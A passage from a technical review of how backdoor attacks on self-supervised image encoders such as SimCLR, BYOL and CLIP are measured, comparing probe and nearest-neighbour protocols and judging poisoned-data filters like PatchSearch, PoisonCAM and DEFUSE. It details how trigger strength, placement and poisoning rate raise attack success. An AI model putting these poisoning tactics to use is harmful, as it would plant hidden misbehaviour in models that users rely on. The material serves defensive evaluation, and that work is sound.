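The team then targeted cats in general by poisoning a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes. Five of the ten classes with the most false positives were cats, led by Egyptian cat with 1,538, tabby cat with 608 and tiger cat with 561. An ASR computed for Egyptian cat alone would be about 3%, but these three classes together received more than 5% of the validation images.

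For such attacks, an evaluator can replace the target class with a group of classes G and calculate the share of triggered images from outside G that the classifier puts into G. The evaluator should choose the group before seeing the results, for example from an existing hierarchy of class names. Otherwise they could simply pick the classes that received the most images. A larger group also has a higher clean-encoder baseline.

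### The strength of the test trigger

The ASR also depends on how strongly the evaluator applies the trigger. CTRL's trigger increases selected frequencies in an image's colour channels by a set magnitude. Li and colleagues poisoned the training images at magnitude 50, then varied the magnitude on the test images. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the ASR rose from 36% at magnitude 50 to 99% at magnitude 250, while the poisoned data and the accuracy on clean images stayed the same.

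Testing at twice the poisoning magnitude, as in their main results, is realistic if the attacker controls the test image. Poisoned images must stay inconspicuous in a dataset, but people might not look closely at an image submitted later. If people inspect test images, the ASR at a lower magnitude is more relevant.

Strengthening the trigger in both the training and test images first raised the ASR to 100% and then lowered it to 0%. Li and colleagues explain that an overly strong trigger dominates the image's features, so triggered images no longer lie near clean images of the target class. Each trigger strength in this experiment produced a different poisoned encoder, whereas the rise from 36% to 99% shows what an attacker could achieve by strengthening only the test trigger.

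An evaluator who increases the trigger's strength at test time should remeasure the clean-encoder baseline at each setting. Li and colleagues plot the ASR against test strength only for backdoored encoders, so their figures do not show how much of the 99% a very strong trigger would reach without a backdoor.

A patch's size and position matter in a similar way. When Li and colleagues fixed Saha and colleagues' patch in the lower right corner instead of placing it at random, the ASR with SimCLR on CIFAR-10 fell from 33.2% to 10.5%. They argue that training crops can easily distort a randomly placed patch. A patch in the corner is probably even easier to cut off.

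### The minimum set of numbers

For each target class, an evaluator needs the accuracy and the number of images wrongly assigned to that class, with and without the trigger, on both encoders. Linear probes and nearest-neighbour votes both require these eight numbers. The table gives them for two of Saha and colleagues' BYOL experiments.

| Measurement | Gas mask, clean encoder | Gas mask, backdoored encoder | Vacuum cleaner, clean encoder | Vacuum cleaner, backdoored encoder |
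|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without trigger | 60.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 62.4% |
| Accuracy with trigger | 53.0% | 19.0% | 53.5% | 42.0% |
| Wrongly assigned to target, without trigger | 32 of 4,950 | 27 of 4,950 | 109 of 4,950 | 93 of 4,950 |
| Wrongly assigned to target, with trigger | 70 of 4,950 | 3,682 of 4,950 | 126 of 4,950 | 289 of 4,950 |

In the gas-mask experiment, the backdoor mainly redirected images to the target class. In the vacuum-cleaner experiment, it lowered accuracy on triggered images by 11.4 points, or about 570 images, but added only 163 images to the target class. Most of the additional errors were therefore images assigned to other wrong classes, which the ASR of 5.8% does not count.

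Readers also need the following details to interpret the eight numbers:

- every target class and trigger tested, with a separate result for each pair as well as the mean
- the trigger's size or magnitude and its position, in both the poisoned images and the test images
- the wrong class that received the most triggered images, and its share, in case that class is not the target
- for a linear probe, the number of labelled images, the training schedule and whether the features were normalised
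- for a nearest-neighbour vote, k, the temperature, and the source of the reference set, including whether it contained poisoned images

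## When the two protocols disagree

A linear probe and a nearest-neighbour vote can give very different attack success rates (ASRs) for the same encoder, even if both use clean labelled images and classify ordinary photographs well. The probe learns how much weight to give each feature, whereas the vote uses a fixed similarity measure and only the closest images. Triggered images may lie far from all clean ones, where the two methods can easily classify them differently.

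### Learned weights and fixed similarity

In a constructed example with three features, "truck" is the target class, "bird" is the only other class and the reference set is clean.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Cosine similarity to the triggered bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average truck | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.38 |
| Average bird | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Triggered bird | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | – |

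Within each class, the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first two features and 0.014 for the third, so the third feature's variance is a fiftieth of the others'. With 5,000 reference images per class, nearly all of the 200 nearest neighbours are birds, so the vote labels the triggered image "bird".

A linear discriminant, a classical linear classifier, weights each feature by the difference between the class averages divided by the feature's variance within the classes. Here the differences are (1, −1, 0.1) and the relative variances are 1, 1 and 1/50, so the weights are (1, −1, 5). The average truck then scores 1.5, the average bird −1 and the triggered bird 3.8. The boundary lies halfway between the two averages, at 0.25, so the discriminant classifies the triggered bird as a truck. If all triggered images resemble this one, the ASR is close to 0% with the vote and 100% with the discriminant.

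The third feature has a large weight because it separates the classes reliably. Trucks and birds differ by only 0.1 on it, but that is seven standard deviations. The triggered image has a value of 0.8, far above any clean image of either class. A linear score keeps rising with the feature, however unusual the value is. The same feature adds only 0.08 to the image's cosine similarity to the average truck.

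As in the earlier example of an under-trained probe, the probe's label for the triggered image can change during training. After the first step, its weights are proportional to (1, −1, 0.1), and it still labels the image "bird". With the boundary halfway between the class averages, the label changes to "truck" once the third weight exceeds about 0.27.

Feature scaling also affects whether the two protocols disagree. The procedures described so far divide each image's vector by its length, which changes little here because all three vectors have lengths close to 1. An evaluator can also standardise each feature by subtracting its mean over the clean images and dividing by its standard deviation. The triggered bird's similarity is then 0.55 to the average truck and −0.55 to the average bird, so the vote gives "truck". A probe on the standardised features also gives "truck" from the first training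 step, so the two protocols agree even though the encoder has not changed.

### What remains of the original image

*Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* splits a triggered image's vector into two parts, and the split shows which attacks are likely to produce this kind of disagreement. One part points in the direction of a target-class image and has length a. The other is at right angles to it and has length r. The cosine similarity to the target-class image is

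cos = a / √(a² + r²)

In the example above, with the average truck as the target-class image, a is 0.38 and r is 0.91. An attack can raise the similarity by increasing a or by shrinking the second part of the vector, which has length r and contains what the encoder still extracts from the original picture. Halving this part would raise the similarity to the average truck to 0.64 and lower the similarity to the average bird to 0.42, so the vote would give "truck". The same change would affect a linear probe's output only to the extent that the probe's weights have a component along this part.

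The paper argues that earlier poisoning attacks increase a but do little to reduce r, and it introduces Noisy Alignment, which is designed to do both. If this is correct, the gap between probe and vote should be larger for the earlier attacks than for Noisy Alignment. The paper uses only a linear probe, so it does not test this prediction.

Sun and colleagues track another fixed measure during pre-training. They compute one average vector for the triggered images and one for each class, then divide the triggered vector's similarity to the target class by its mean similarity to all classes. A value above 1 means the triggered images are closer to the target than to a typical class. In the three-feature example the value is 0.86, which suggests the attack failed, but the linear discriminant labels the image as the target.

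### Target images on the wrong side of the boundary

The nearest-neighbour vote can also give a higher ASR than the linear probe. Suppose a clean reference set contains 5,000 trucks and 5,000 birds, with two features each. Most of the trucks (4,500) lie at (1, 0), and the other 500, which are toy trucks, lie at (−0.6, 0.8). Half of the birds lie at (0, 1) and half at (−1, 0), one group on each side of the toy trucks.

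No straight line separates these trucks from these birds. The linear classifier with the lowest cross-entropy puts the toy trucks on the birds' side and labels the other 95% correctly. If the encoder sends every triggered image to (−0.6, 0.8), all 200 nearest neighbours are toy trucks. The ASR is then 100% with the nearest-neighbour vote and 0% with the linear probe.

The vote depends on how many toy trucks the reference set contains. If the evaluator stores only 50 images per class in the same proportions, five toy trucks remain. With k = 20, the neighbours are these five trucks and 15 birds, so a simple count gives "bird". A weighted vote with a temperature of 0.1 still gives "truck", because the trucks' weights sum to about 110,000 and the birds' to about 45,000.

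Real encoders have hundreds of features, which give a linear classifier many more ways to separate a small group, so a probe may well label the toy trucks correctly. Poisoned images in the reference set form the same kind of small group, and they could be a more common reason why the nearest-neighbour vote scores high and the probe scores low.

### The entanglement ratio

In the CTRL paper, Li and colleagues compared the entanglement ratio, the average share of a triggered image's neighbours that belong to the target class, with the success of a trained classifier. For M triggered images with K neighbours each, the ratio is

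ER = (1/M) Σⱼ nⱼ / K

Here nⱼ is the number of neighbours of triggered image j that belong to the target class. Li and colleagues set K to 100 and M to 1,000. They drew the neighbours from 800 clean CIFAR-10 images per class, each altered in ten random ways, for a total of 80,000 vectors. The 1,000 images that received the trigger were not among these clean images. Since each clean image appears ten times, 100 neighbours could come from as few as ten images.

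The ratio can differ from the ASR of a nearest-neighbour vote. If every triggered image has 40 neighbours from the target class and 30 from each of two other classes, the ratio is 40%, but a simple vote has an ASR of 100%. If each has 45 neighbours from the target class and 55 from one other class, the ratio rises to 45%, but the ASR is 0%. The two measures are certain to agree only when the ratio is close to 0% or 100%.

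Li and colleagues calculated the ratio in the earlier experiment, in which they strengthened the trigger in both the training and test images. The ratio rose from about 0% to 100% and then gradually fell back towards 0%. The ASR also rose and fell, but it started falling at a stronger trigger. So at some trigger strengths, the classifier still labelled many triggered images as the target class even though fewer of their neighbours belonged to it.

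They explain the delay by how a classifier divides the whole feature space. The region it assigns to the target class extends beyond that class's clean images, so a triggered image can move away from them and lose them as neighbours while staying inside the region. The ASR falls only after the image crosses a boundary. The same happens in the three-feature example, where the triggered bird lies far out on the truck side.

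The paper also offers a theoretical reason why the ratio should rise and then fall. It assumes that the vector of a triggered image is a mixture, with weight 1 − α on the original image and α on the trigger. A stronger trigger means a larger α. Under further assumptions about how the encoder arranges its vectors, the expected similarity between a triggered image and a clean image of the target class is at least

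α − ε / (2(1 − α))

where ε is a small number between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.02, this lower bound is 0.09 at α = 0.1, 0.80 at α = 0.9 and −0.01 at α = 0.99. But a falling lower bound means only that the theorem guarantees less similarity. It does not prove that the actual similarity falls, so the evidence for the decline comes from the experiment.

This experiment is the closest direct evidence that nearest-neighbour classification and a trained classifier can give different results for a backdoored encoder. It doesn't show how large the difference would be for a linear probe, because the trained classifier was a two-layer network, which can learn nonlinear boundaries. The experiment also covers only one attack on CIFAR-10.

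### Supervised and contrastive attacks

In their later study of defences, Li and colleagues compared backdoors in contrastive encoders with backdoors in ordinary supervised classifiers, and they changed the definition of the entanglement ratio. They started from 1,000 clean images of the target class instead of from triggered images. The pool of possible neighbours contained 800 images from each class, plus 800 poisoned images that they treated as a class of their own. They then calculated what share of the neighbours came from each class. (CIFAR-100 has only 600 images per class, so the samples there probably included repeated or altered copies.)

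With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% of the neighbours were poisoned images, and roughly the same share came from the target class. In the supervised models, poisoned images were no more common among the neighbours than images from an unrelated class. Yet the three supervised attacks on CIFAR-100 had attack success rates between 83.7% and 99.7%. The neighbour result for the supervised models matches the earlier feature plot of a supervised classifier, in which triggered images formed a separate group.

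This does not show that a nearest-neighbour vote would have failed on the supervised models. The new ratio counts poisoned images around clean trucks, for instance, whereas a vote with a clean reference set uses the clean images nearest to a triggered one. If the triggered images form a separate group, clean trucks may have no triggered neighbours, but the clean images closest to that group could still be trucks. The vote would then label every triggered image "truck".

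The 31% for MoCo is also hard to interpret by itself. The contrastive attacks add the trigger to pictures of the target class, and these would lie among other pictures of that class even if the trigger had no effect on the encoder. The comparison with supervised training is more informative, since two of the three supervised attacks also poisoned only target-class pictures. In those two attacks, the trigger evidently moved the pictures away from their own class.

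The neighbour measure and the ASR also diverged in another of the study's experiments. Li and colleagues cut off a backdoored SimCLR encoder at different depths, trained a classifier on the features at each point and recalculated the entanglement ratios. From the earliest point to the full encoder, the ASR rose from 15.2% to 86.4% and clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1%, but the entanglement ratios showed a similar pattern at all depths. At the earliest point, the poisoned pictures were already mixed with the target class, but the trigger seldom made the classifier choose that class for other pictures.

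An evaluator comparing nearest-neighbour results with an ASR should therefore use the first definition of the ratio and restrict it to triggered images from non-target classes, so that both measures are computed on the same images.

### Agreement on clean images

The two protocols rank clean encoders in nearly the same order. *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification* (Marks, Knott and colleagues, 2024) ranked 26 models pre-trained on ImageNet by their accuracy under several protocols. The correlation between the linear and nearest-neighbour rankings was 0.99 on ImageNet, where 1 would mean identical orders.

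Even with a correlation of 0.99, models close in rank can swap places between protocols. If 26 models are split into 13 neighbouring pairs and each pair swaps places, the rank correlation is still 0.991. A correlation this high is therefore consistent with the earlier case, where the order of BYOL and Barlow Twins depended on the protocol.

The result also depends on scaling. Marks and colleagues obtained 0.99 after normalising each feature, using batch normalisation for the probe and the standardisation described above for the vote. Normalisation raised accuracy substantially for models whose features have very different scales, such as SimSiam and MaskFeat (which learns by predicting hidden parts of an image), but made no difference for DINO. An evaluator who only divides each vector by its length cannot assume the same agreement, particularly for SimSiam, which many backdoor studies include.

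Marks and colleagues also measured how well a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicts its rank on eleven other datasets. When the new dataset had different classes, nearest-neighbour accuracy on it had a correlation of 0.96 with nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet and 0.95 with linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. Both predictions were less reliable when the classes stayed the same but the style of the pictures changed. Marks and colleagues conclude that these protocols can predict the order of models but not their absolute accuracy.

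None of this establishes that the two protocols would agree on an ASR. Clean test images mostly lie near the labelled images, where both classifiers have data. In the three-feature example, both classifiers label practically every clean image correctly but give the triggered one different labels. The weaker results for changes of style are another reason for doubt, since a trigger also changes how an image looks, although adding a small patch is very different from turning a photograph into a sketch.

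### Evidence from attacks

None of the attack studies discussed so far reports both linear and nearest-neighbour ASR for the same encoders, and it may be that no published study does. Several groups have run CTRL on CIFAR-10 with different classifiers. The table gives each ASR, with the backdoored encoder's clean accuracy in brackets.

| Study | Classifier | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
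| Li and colleagues, CTRL | Two-layer network | 85.3% (80.5%) | 61.9% (82.2%) | 74.9% (82.0%) |
| *Noisy Alignment*, pre-training without blur | Linear probe | 81.1% (69.1%) | 67.9% (82.3%) | 68.5% (70.4%) |
| *Noisy Alignment*, pre-training with blur | Linear probe | 22.0% (72.4%) | 13.4% (84.1%) | 13.4% (72.9%) |
| Sun and colleagues | Nearest-neighbour vote | 32.2% (89.8%) | 23.9% (91.3%) | 34.8% (90.3%) |

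In the first two rows and the last, which all come from pre-training without blurred views, the ASR is much lower with a vote than with a trained classifier, but the encoders also differ. Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between their results and those of Li and colleagues to their pre-training code, which produced encoders with about 90% clean accuracy instead of about 80%. Pre-training can have a large effect. In the two rows with a linear probe, adding blur lowered the ASR with SimCLR from 81.1% to 22.0%. The similar ASRs in the first two rows may be partly a coincidence, because the *Noisy Alignment* experiments used about 2,500 poisoned images and Li and colleagues used 500.

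On other datasets, the vote does not always give the lower result. Across three datasets and three pre-training methods, Sun and colleagues report a higher ASR for CTRL than Li and colleagues in three of nine cases. With BYOL on CIFAR-100, for example, Sun and colleagues report 85.7% and Li and colleagues report 42.3%. For SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-100, the vote gave between 10.2% and 41.6%, while the two-layer network gave between 4.2% and 6.3%. These results suggest that the vote does not always understate an attack.

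Sun and colleagues' tests of defences come closest to a paired comparison. They normally used a vote, but replaced it with a network of three linear layers in these tests because some of the defences require a trainable classifier. BLTO's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 90.3% in these tests before any defence was applied, compared with 91.3% using the vote in their main results for SimCLR. Both figures may come from SimCLR encoders, since one of the defence tests names SimCLR, but the paper does not state whether they come from the same encoder or which classifier produced the 90.3%.

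If the figures are comparable, their agreement is expected. BLTO's triggered images overlap with clean trucks in a two-dimensional plot of the features, so their nearest neighbours should be trucks and a linear probe should also classify them as trucks. An attack with a moderate ASR would be a harder test of whether the two protocols agree.

### Comparing the protocols image by image

A paired experiment needs one frozen encoder and one clean labelled set, used both to train the probe and as the nearest-neighbour reference set. Both classifiers should receive the same normalised features. The evaluator then records the label each classifier predicts for every triggered image from a non-target class.

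Comparing only the two ASRs can hide disagreement. If both are 50%, the two classifiers may have chosen the target class for exactly the same images or for entirely different ones. In a constructed example with 9,000 triggered images, the counts could be:

| | Vote: target | Vote: another class | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: target | 4,000 | 1,400 | 5,400 |
| Probe: another class | 500 | 3,100 | 3,600 |
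| Total | 4,500 | 4,500 | 9,000 |

The ASR is 60% with the probe and 50% with the vote, a difference of ten points, but the classifiers disagree about the target on 1,900 images, or 21%. Let b be the number of images that only the probe assigns to the target, c the number that only the vote does, and n the total. The difference between the ASRs and its approximate standard error are

difference = (b − c) / n

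standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The standard error here is about 0.5 points, so the choice of test images is very unlikely to explain the difference. This standard error applies only to this encoder and these two fitted classifiers.

For each of the 1,400 and 500 images on which only one classifier chose the target, the evaluator can list the neighbours with their labels and calculate how much each feature contributed to the probe's score. A few features with extreme values would support the explanation in the three-feature example. Neighbours from one small group within the target class would suggest the toy-truck case.

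In the table below, "high" and "low" ASR are relative to the ASR with the same trigger and type of classifier on a clean encoder.

| Outcome | What it suggests | What could mimic it | Check that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Triggered images lie among clean target images and on their side of the linear boundary | A trigger that resembles the target class, as *Noisy Alignment* reports for BLTO, if the evaluator has no baseline; poisoned images in the shared labelled set | The same trigger on a clean encoder; both classifiers refitted with verified clean images |
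| Both low | The trigger does not move images to this target class | A backdoor towards another class; a test trigger that is too weak; a faulty implementation of the attack | Most common wrong label; similarity among triggered images; a stronger test trigger; reproduction of a published result |
| Only the probe high | Triggered images lie beyond the clean target images, or a feature with little normal variation carries them across the boundary | Features on very different scales; poisoned images among the probe's labels but not in the reference set; too large a k for the reference set | Both protocols repeated on standardised features; the probe refitted with clean labels; several values of k |
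| Only the vote high | Triggered images lie next to a small group of target images that the linear boundary leaves on the wrong side | Poisoned images in the reference set; a vote on the projector's output; a probe with too few labels or too little training | Count of neighbours that carry the trigger; a vote on the encoder's own output with a clean reference set; more labels and longer training for the probe |

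## Judging a defence that removes poisoned training images

If an attacker has poisoned the pre-training data, a defender can try to find and delete the poisoned images, then pre-train a new encoder on the rest. Users receive the new encoder, so the evaluator has to measure its clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Papers on such filters also report how many of the poisoned images the filter found. Counting them takes less compute because it doesn't require a second pre-training run, but the count is a poor substitute for the new encoder's ASR.

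### Why high recall can leave a working backdoor

Suppose a dataset of N images contains P poisoned ones, and the filter removes R images, of which T are poisoned. The usual detection measures are

recall = T / P

precision = T / R

false positive rate = (R − T) / (N − P)

Recall is the share of poisoned images the filter finds, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it deletes. Neither measures what the new encoder learns from the poisoned images the filter misses.

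In their later study of defences, Li and colleagues measured both detection and ASR for a density-based filter. They had noticed that triggered images lie much closer together in feature space than clean images of any class do. Their filter encodes all the training images with the backdoored encoder, groups the vectors with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN and deletes the densest clusters. DBSCAN's two settings are the largest distance at which two images count as neighbours and N_min, the smallest number of images that can form a cluster.

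The table shows results for CTRL's frequency trigger with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. The fifth and sixth columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming 50,000 training images and false positives spread evenly across the classes.

| Poisoning rate | N_min | Recall | False positive rate | Poisoned images left | Their share of the remaining target class | Clean accuracy after retraining | ASR after retraining |
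|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 10.2% | 17 | 0.4% | 80.1% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 0.4% | 100 | 2.2% | 81.8% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 9.8% | 30 | 1.3% | 77.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 0.4% | 55 | 2.2% | 78.1% | 59.8% |

The last run has the second-highest recall and the highest ASR. The poisoned share of the remaining target class fits the results better than the number of poisoned images left, since 55 of them produced a higher ASR than 100 did. At a poisoning rate of 5%, half of the 5,000 target-class images carry the trigger, so deleting them removes half the class. Four runs are too few to establish a rule, but an evaluator can easily report the poisoned share.

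The filter's main weakness is its sensitivity to N_min. A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so cannot use it to choose between 30 and 100. Setting N_min to 30 also deletes about a tenth of the clean images. OPTICS, another clustering algorithm, depends less on its settings and reached a recall of 99.6% with no false positives at 1% poisoning. However, it took 1.5 hours, compared with about ten seconds for DBSCAN, and Li and colleagues don't report the ASR after retraining on the images it kept.

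Even the 13.3% ASR after filtering is hard to interpret, because the study reports no clean-encoder baseline for this trigger. The filter clearly helped, since the ASR at 1% poisoning was 98.3% before filtering. If the baseline was close to 10%, as it can be on CIFAR-10, the filter removed nearly all of the backdoor.

### PatchSearch

Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023) introduced PatchSearch in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, presented at CVPR. It targets the patch attack of Saha and colleagues and needs no labels or trusted images. The filter works as follows:

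1. Pre-train an encoder on the poisoned data and group the images' vectors into 1,000 clusters. The clusters stand in for the missing classes.
2. For a given image, use Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the pixels with the most influence on a decision, to find out which part of the image determines its cluster. Cut out the most influential 60 × 60 patch as a candidate trigger.
3. Paste the candidate onto 1,000 other images and count how many move to the first image's cluster. This count is the image's poison score.
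4. Score two random images from each cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters remain. This takes about 8,000 scores instead of 127,000.
5. Paste the 20 highest-scoring patches onto training images and train a small network to tell these images from unaltered ones. Delete every training image that the network classifies as poisoned.

The last step uses a short list of suspect images to build a filter for the whole dataset. With 0.5% poisoning and BYOL, 99.5% of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. The final network then reached 98.0% recall and 58.8% precision, deleting about 1,115 images. About 13 of the 650 poisoned images remained.

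To score the encoders, Tejankar and colleagues trained a linear layer on a clean, labelled 1% of the training set. They averaged the results over five evaluation runs and the ten target classes of Saha and colleagues. ViT-B in the table is a vision transformer that Tejankar and colleagues pre-trained with MoCo v3, a version of MoCo.

| Encoder | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy before filtering | Clean accuracy after | ASR before filtering | ASR after | Clean-encoder baseline |
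|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 0.5% | 70.6% | 70.2% | 34.5% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| ViT-B, MoCo v3 | 1.0% | 70.7% | 70.1% | 51.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 50.0% | 49.7% | 14.2% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 0.5% | 66.5% | 66.4% | 42.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

In every case, the ASR fell almost to the baseline and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Accuracy on triggered images also recovered, for example from 35.3% to 61.5% with BYOL, so the filter removed the trigger's damage to accuracy as well as the misclassification into the target class.

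For the MoCo v2 row, Tejankar and colleagues filtered the data with a ViT-B encoder and then pre-trained MoCo v2 on the result. They did this because PatchSearch could not reliably find the poison with the MoCo v2 encoder, where only 52.5% of the 20 top-ranked images were poisoned. A weak backdoor can be harder to find because the trigger has less influence on the clusters. Using MoCo v2 for both filtering and pre-training would probably give a worse result than this row shows.

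The appendix to *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* includes a CIFAR-10 experiment in which the filter removed every poisoned image and the published ASR was 8.2%. The clean encoder's ASR was 7.4%, so nearly all of the 8.2% was the baseline. These rates were calculated over all 10,000 test images, although only 9,000 belong to classes other than the target. Dividing by 9,000 raises the ASR from 8.2% to 9.1% after filtering, from 7.4% to 8.2% for the clean encoder, and from 61.9% to 68.7% for the backdoored encoder.

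Tejankar and colleagues also combined PatchSearch with i-CutMix, which pastes pieces of other images into the training images during pre-training. For ViT-B at 0.5% poisoning, i-CutMix alone lowered the ASR from 34.5% to 4.9%, and the combination lowered it to 0.4%. An evaluator who tested only the combination would credit PatchSearch with much of the reduction that i-CutMix achieves alone.

On unpoisoned data, the PatchSearch filter deleted about 6,000 images, or 5%, and clean accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.2%. PatchSearch assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, so these results do not extend to triggers such as CTRL's, which cover the whole image.

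### Cluster Activation Masking

*Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023, later revised) replaces the Grad-CAM step. Its filter, PoisonCAM, makes 256 copies of each image, blanks out a random 60 × 60 window in each, and checks which cluster each copy belongs to. If the image is poisoned, hiding the trigger should move the copy out of the trigger's cluster.

Each copy j receives a score a_j. The score is 1 if the copy moves to a different cluster from most of the others. Otherwise it is the copy's distance from the cluster centre, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let m_j be 1 for the pixels hidden in copy j and 0 elsewhere. The map of suspicious pixels is

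A = Σⱼ mⱼaⱼ / Σⱼ mⱼ

Each pixel's value is the average score of the copies in which that pixel was hidden. The method takes the window with the highest total as the candidate trigger. As in PatchSearch, it then pastes candidates onto other images, searches the clusters and trains a network on the 20 top-ranked patches.

The scoring also follows PatchSearch, with a linear classifier trained on a clean, labelled 1% of the data and five runs per result. The researchers reran PatchSearch from its official code, using ViT-B and MoCo v3, and got much worse detection results than the original study. The table shows averages over ten target classes.

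| Filter | Poisoning rate | Images removed | Recall | Precision | Clean accuracy after retraining | ASR before filtering | ASR after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSearch, original study | 0.5% | 1,567 | 98.8% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| PatchSearch, second study | 0.5% | 12,808 | 84.4% | 5.4% | 66.9% | 38.8% | 4.8% |
| PoisonCAM | 0.5% | 1,571 | 98.7% | 49.3% | 69.7% | 38.8% | 0.7% |
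| PatchSearch, original study | 1.0% | 2,368 | 99.0% | 59.5% | 70.1% | 51.2% | 1.5% |
| PatchSearch, second study | 1.0% | 10,741 | 99.0% | 20.9% | 67.4% | 50.4% | 2.0% |
| PoisonCAM | 1.0% | 2,215 | 99.1% | 64.3% | 69.2% | 50.4% | 1.1% |

PoisonCAM's results are very close to those Tejankar and colleagues reported for PatchSearch. Its advantage therefore depends on the second PatchSearch run, and the paper does not explain why that run deleted about eight times as many images as the original at 0.5% poisoning.

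The averages also don't show how much the ASR varied between target classes. After the second PatchSearch run at 0.5% poisoning, the ASR was 24.5% for "laptop" and 15.1% for "pirate ship", but at most 3.5% for the other eight classes. If the attack had targeted either "laptop" or "pirate ship", the defender would still have had a working backdoor.

For "Rottweiler", by contrast, PatchSearch detected triggers poorly but still led to a low ASR. Only 3% of its 100 top-ranked patches were triggers, compared with 96% for PoisonCAM, a contrast reported in the paper's abstract. Yet the ASR after retraining was 0.4% with PatchSearch and 0.5% with PoisonCAM. A few triggers among the 20 top-ranked patches may have been enough to train the final network, while the other patches may have caused it to delete clean images too. Clean accuracy was 68.0% with PatchSearch and 70.6% with PoisonCAM.

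A filter that deletes enough clean images can suppress an attack while harming the model. For this reason, *SAGE* (2026), which tests filters for a different kind of poisoning, reports the share of the data removed and how many of the removed images were clean.

PoisonCAM's results on STL-10 show why an evaluator should report accuracy on triggered images alongside the ASR. With "car" as the target, the filter lowered the ASR from 41.3% to 3.1%, but accuracy on triggered images rose only from 41.2% to 43.6%, compared with 62.8% on clean images. Either some damage from the backdoor remained or the patch itself makes the images hard to recognise. The clean encoder's accuracy on triggered images would show which, but the paper does not report it.

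### DEFUSE

*DEFUSE* (August 2026) looks for images whose content does not match their feature vector. It trains an image generator to reconstruct a picture from the vector alone, then compares the original and the reconstruction using DINOv2, a separate public encoder. If the backdoored encoder maps a picture of a dog with the trigger to the vector of a banana, the reconstruction may show a banana, and its low similarity to the original marks the image as suspect. The method makes no assumption about the trigger's shape.

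The test covers seven backdoored encoders. Four come from poisoned data, and the other three (BadEncoder, DRUPE and BadCLIP) come from an attacker who controls the training. The researchers measured attack success rate with a linear probe for the ResNet-18 encoders and with zero-shot classification for the CLIP encoders.

| Attack | Encoder | Clean accuracy | ASR | DEFUSE recall | DEFUSE precision |
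|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | ResNet-18 | 65.1% | 51.2% | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| CTRL | CLIP | 52.3% | 63.6% | 75.5% | 77.0% |
| BLTO | ResNet-18 | 65.7% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 81.4% |
| Poisoned image-caption pairs | CLIP | 62.9% | 95.2% | 98.0% | 92.3% |
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 62.0% | 84.1% | 93.4% | 84.3% |
| DRUPE | ResNet-18 | 59.3% | 99.8% | 80.2% | 84.7% |
| BadCLIP | CLIP | 60.1% | 88.9% | 92.2% | 83.2% |

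These precision figures would not carry over to a real training set. Detectors that performed no better than guessing had a precision of about 50% in the same test, which implies that about half the test images carried the trigger. If π is the share of poisoned images, r the recall and q the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

For SSL-Backdoor, a recall of 85.2% and a precision of 81.0% on balanced data imply a false positive rate of about 20%. If only 1% of the images were poisoned, the same detector would have a precision of about 4% and would delete a fifth of the dataset.

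A supplementary experiment uses a more realistic mix, in which 1% of the data is poisoned, and lets each filter delete at most 10% of the data. Clean accuracy and ASR after filtering differ between filters, which implies that the researchers trained new encoders, although they do not describe the retraining. These results are for SSL-Backdoor. DBCL and DeDe are two other detectors, and "classifier" refers to an additional network that identifies poisoned images and needs 10,000 clean training images.

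| Filter | Recall | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 65.1% | 51.2% |
| PatchSearch without classifier | 23.1% | 65.2% | 58.1% |
| PatchSearch with classifier | 98.3% | 66.5% | 0.9% |
| DBCL | 8.5% | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| DeDe | 12.2% | 66.1% | 68.7% |
| DEFUSE without classifier | 43.8% | 65.9% | 49.1% |
| DEFUSE with classifier | 99.8% | 65.8% | 0.1% |

Without the classifier, DEFUSE found nearly half the poisoned images but left the ASR almost unchanged. Both methods needed the classifier to be effective. The original PatchSearch includes it in the filter, so the row without it describes an incomplete version. With the classifier, the two methods differ by less than one percentage point of ASR on this attack, but DEFUSE has a much clearer lead on the two CLIP attacks in the experiment. Its ASR on those is at most 0.1%, against 93.0% and 76.2% for PatchSearch.

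DBCL removed 8.5% of the poison, yet the ASR rose by almost 20 points. The most likely explanation is variation between pre-training runs, though the loss of clean images could also have contributed. The difference between 51.2% and 49.1% is therefore too small to show whether DEFUSE without the classifier helped.

In the same experiment, the reported ASR for BadEncoder also fell from 84.1% to 0.1% after DEFUSE with the classifier. This result is hard to interpret without knowing which training the researchers repeated. BadEncoder alters the weights directly, so a defender who pre-trained a new encoder independently would get rid of the backdoor even if the filter failed.

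### How a nearest-neighbour score can mislead

If a nearest-neighbour vote uses the pre-training data as its reference set, filtering that data changes both the encoder and the reference images. Removing triggered images from the reference set can lower the ASR even without retraining the encoder, as in the earlier voting example.

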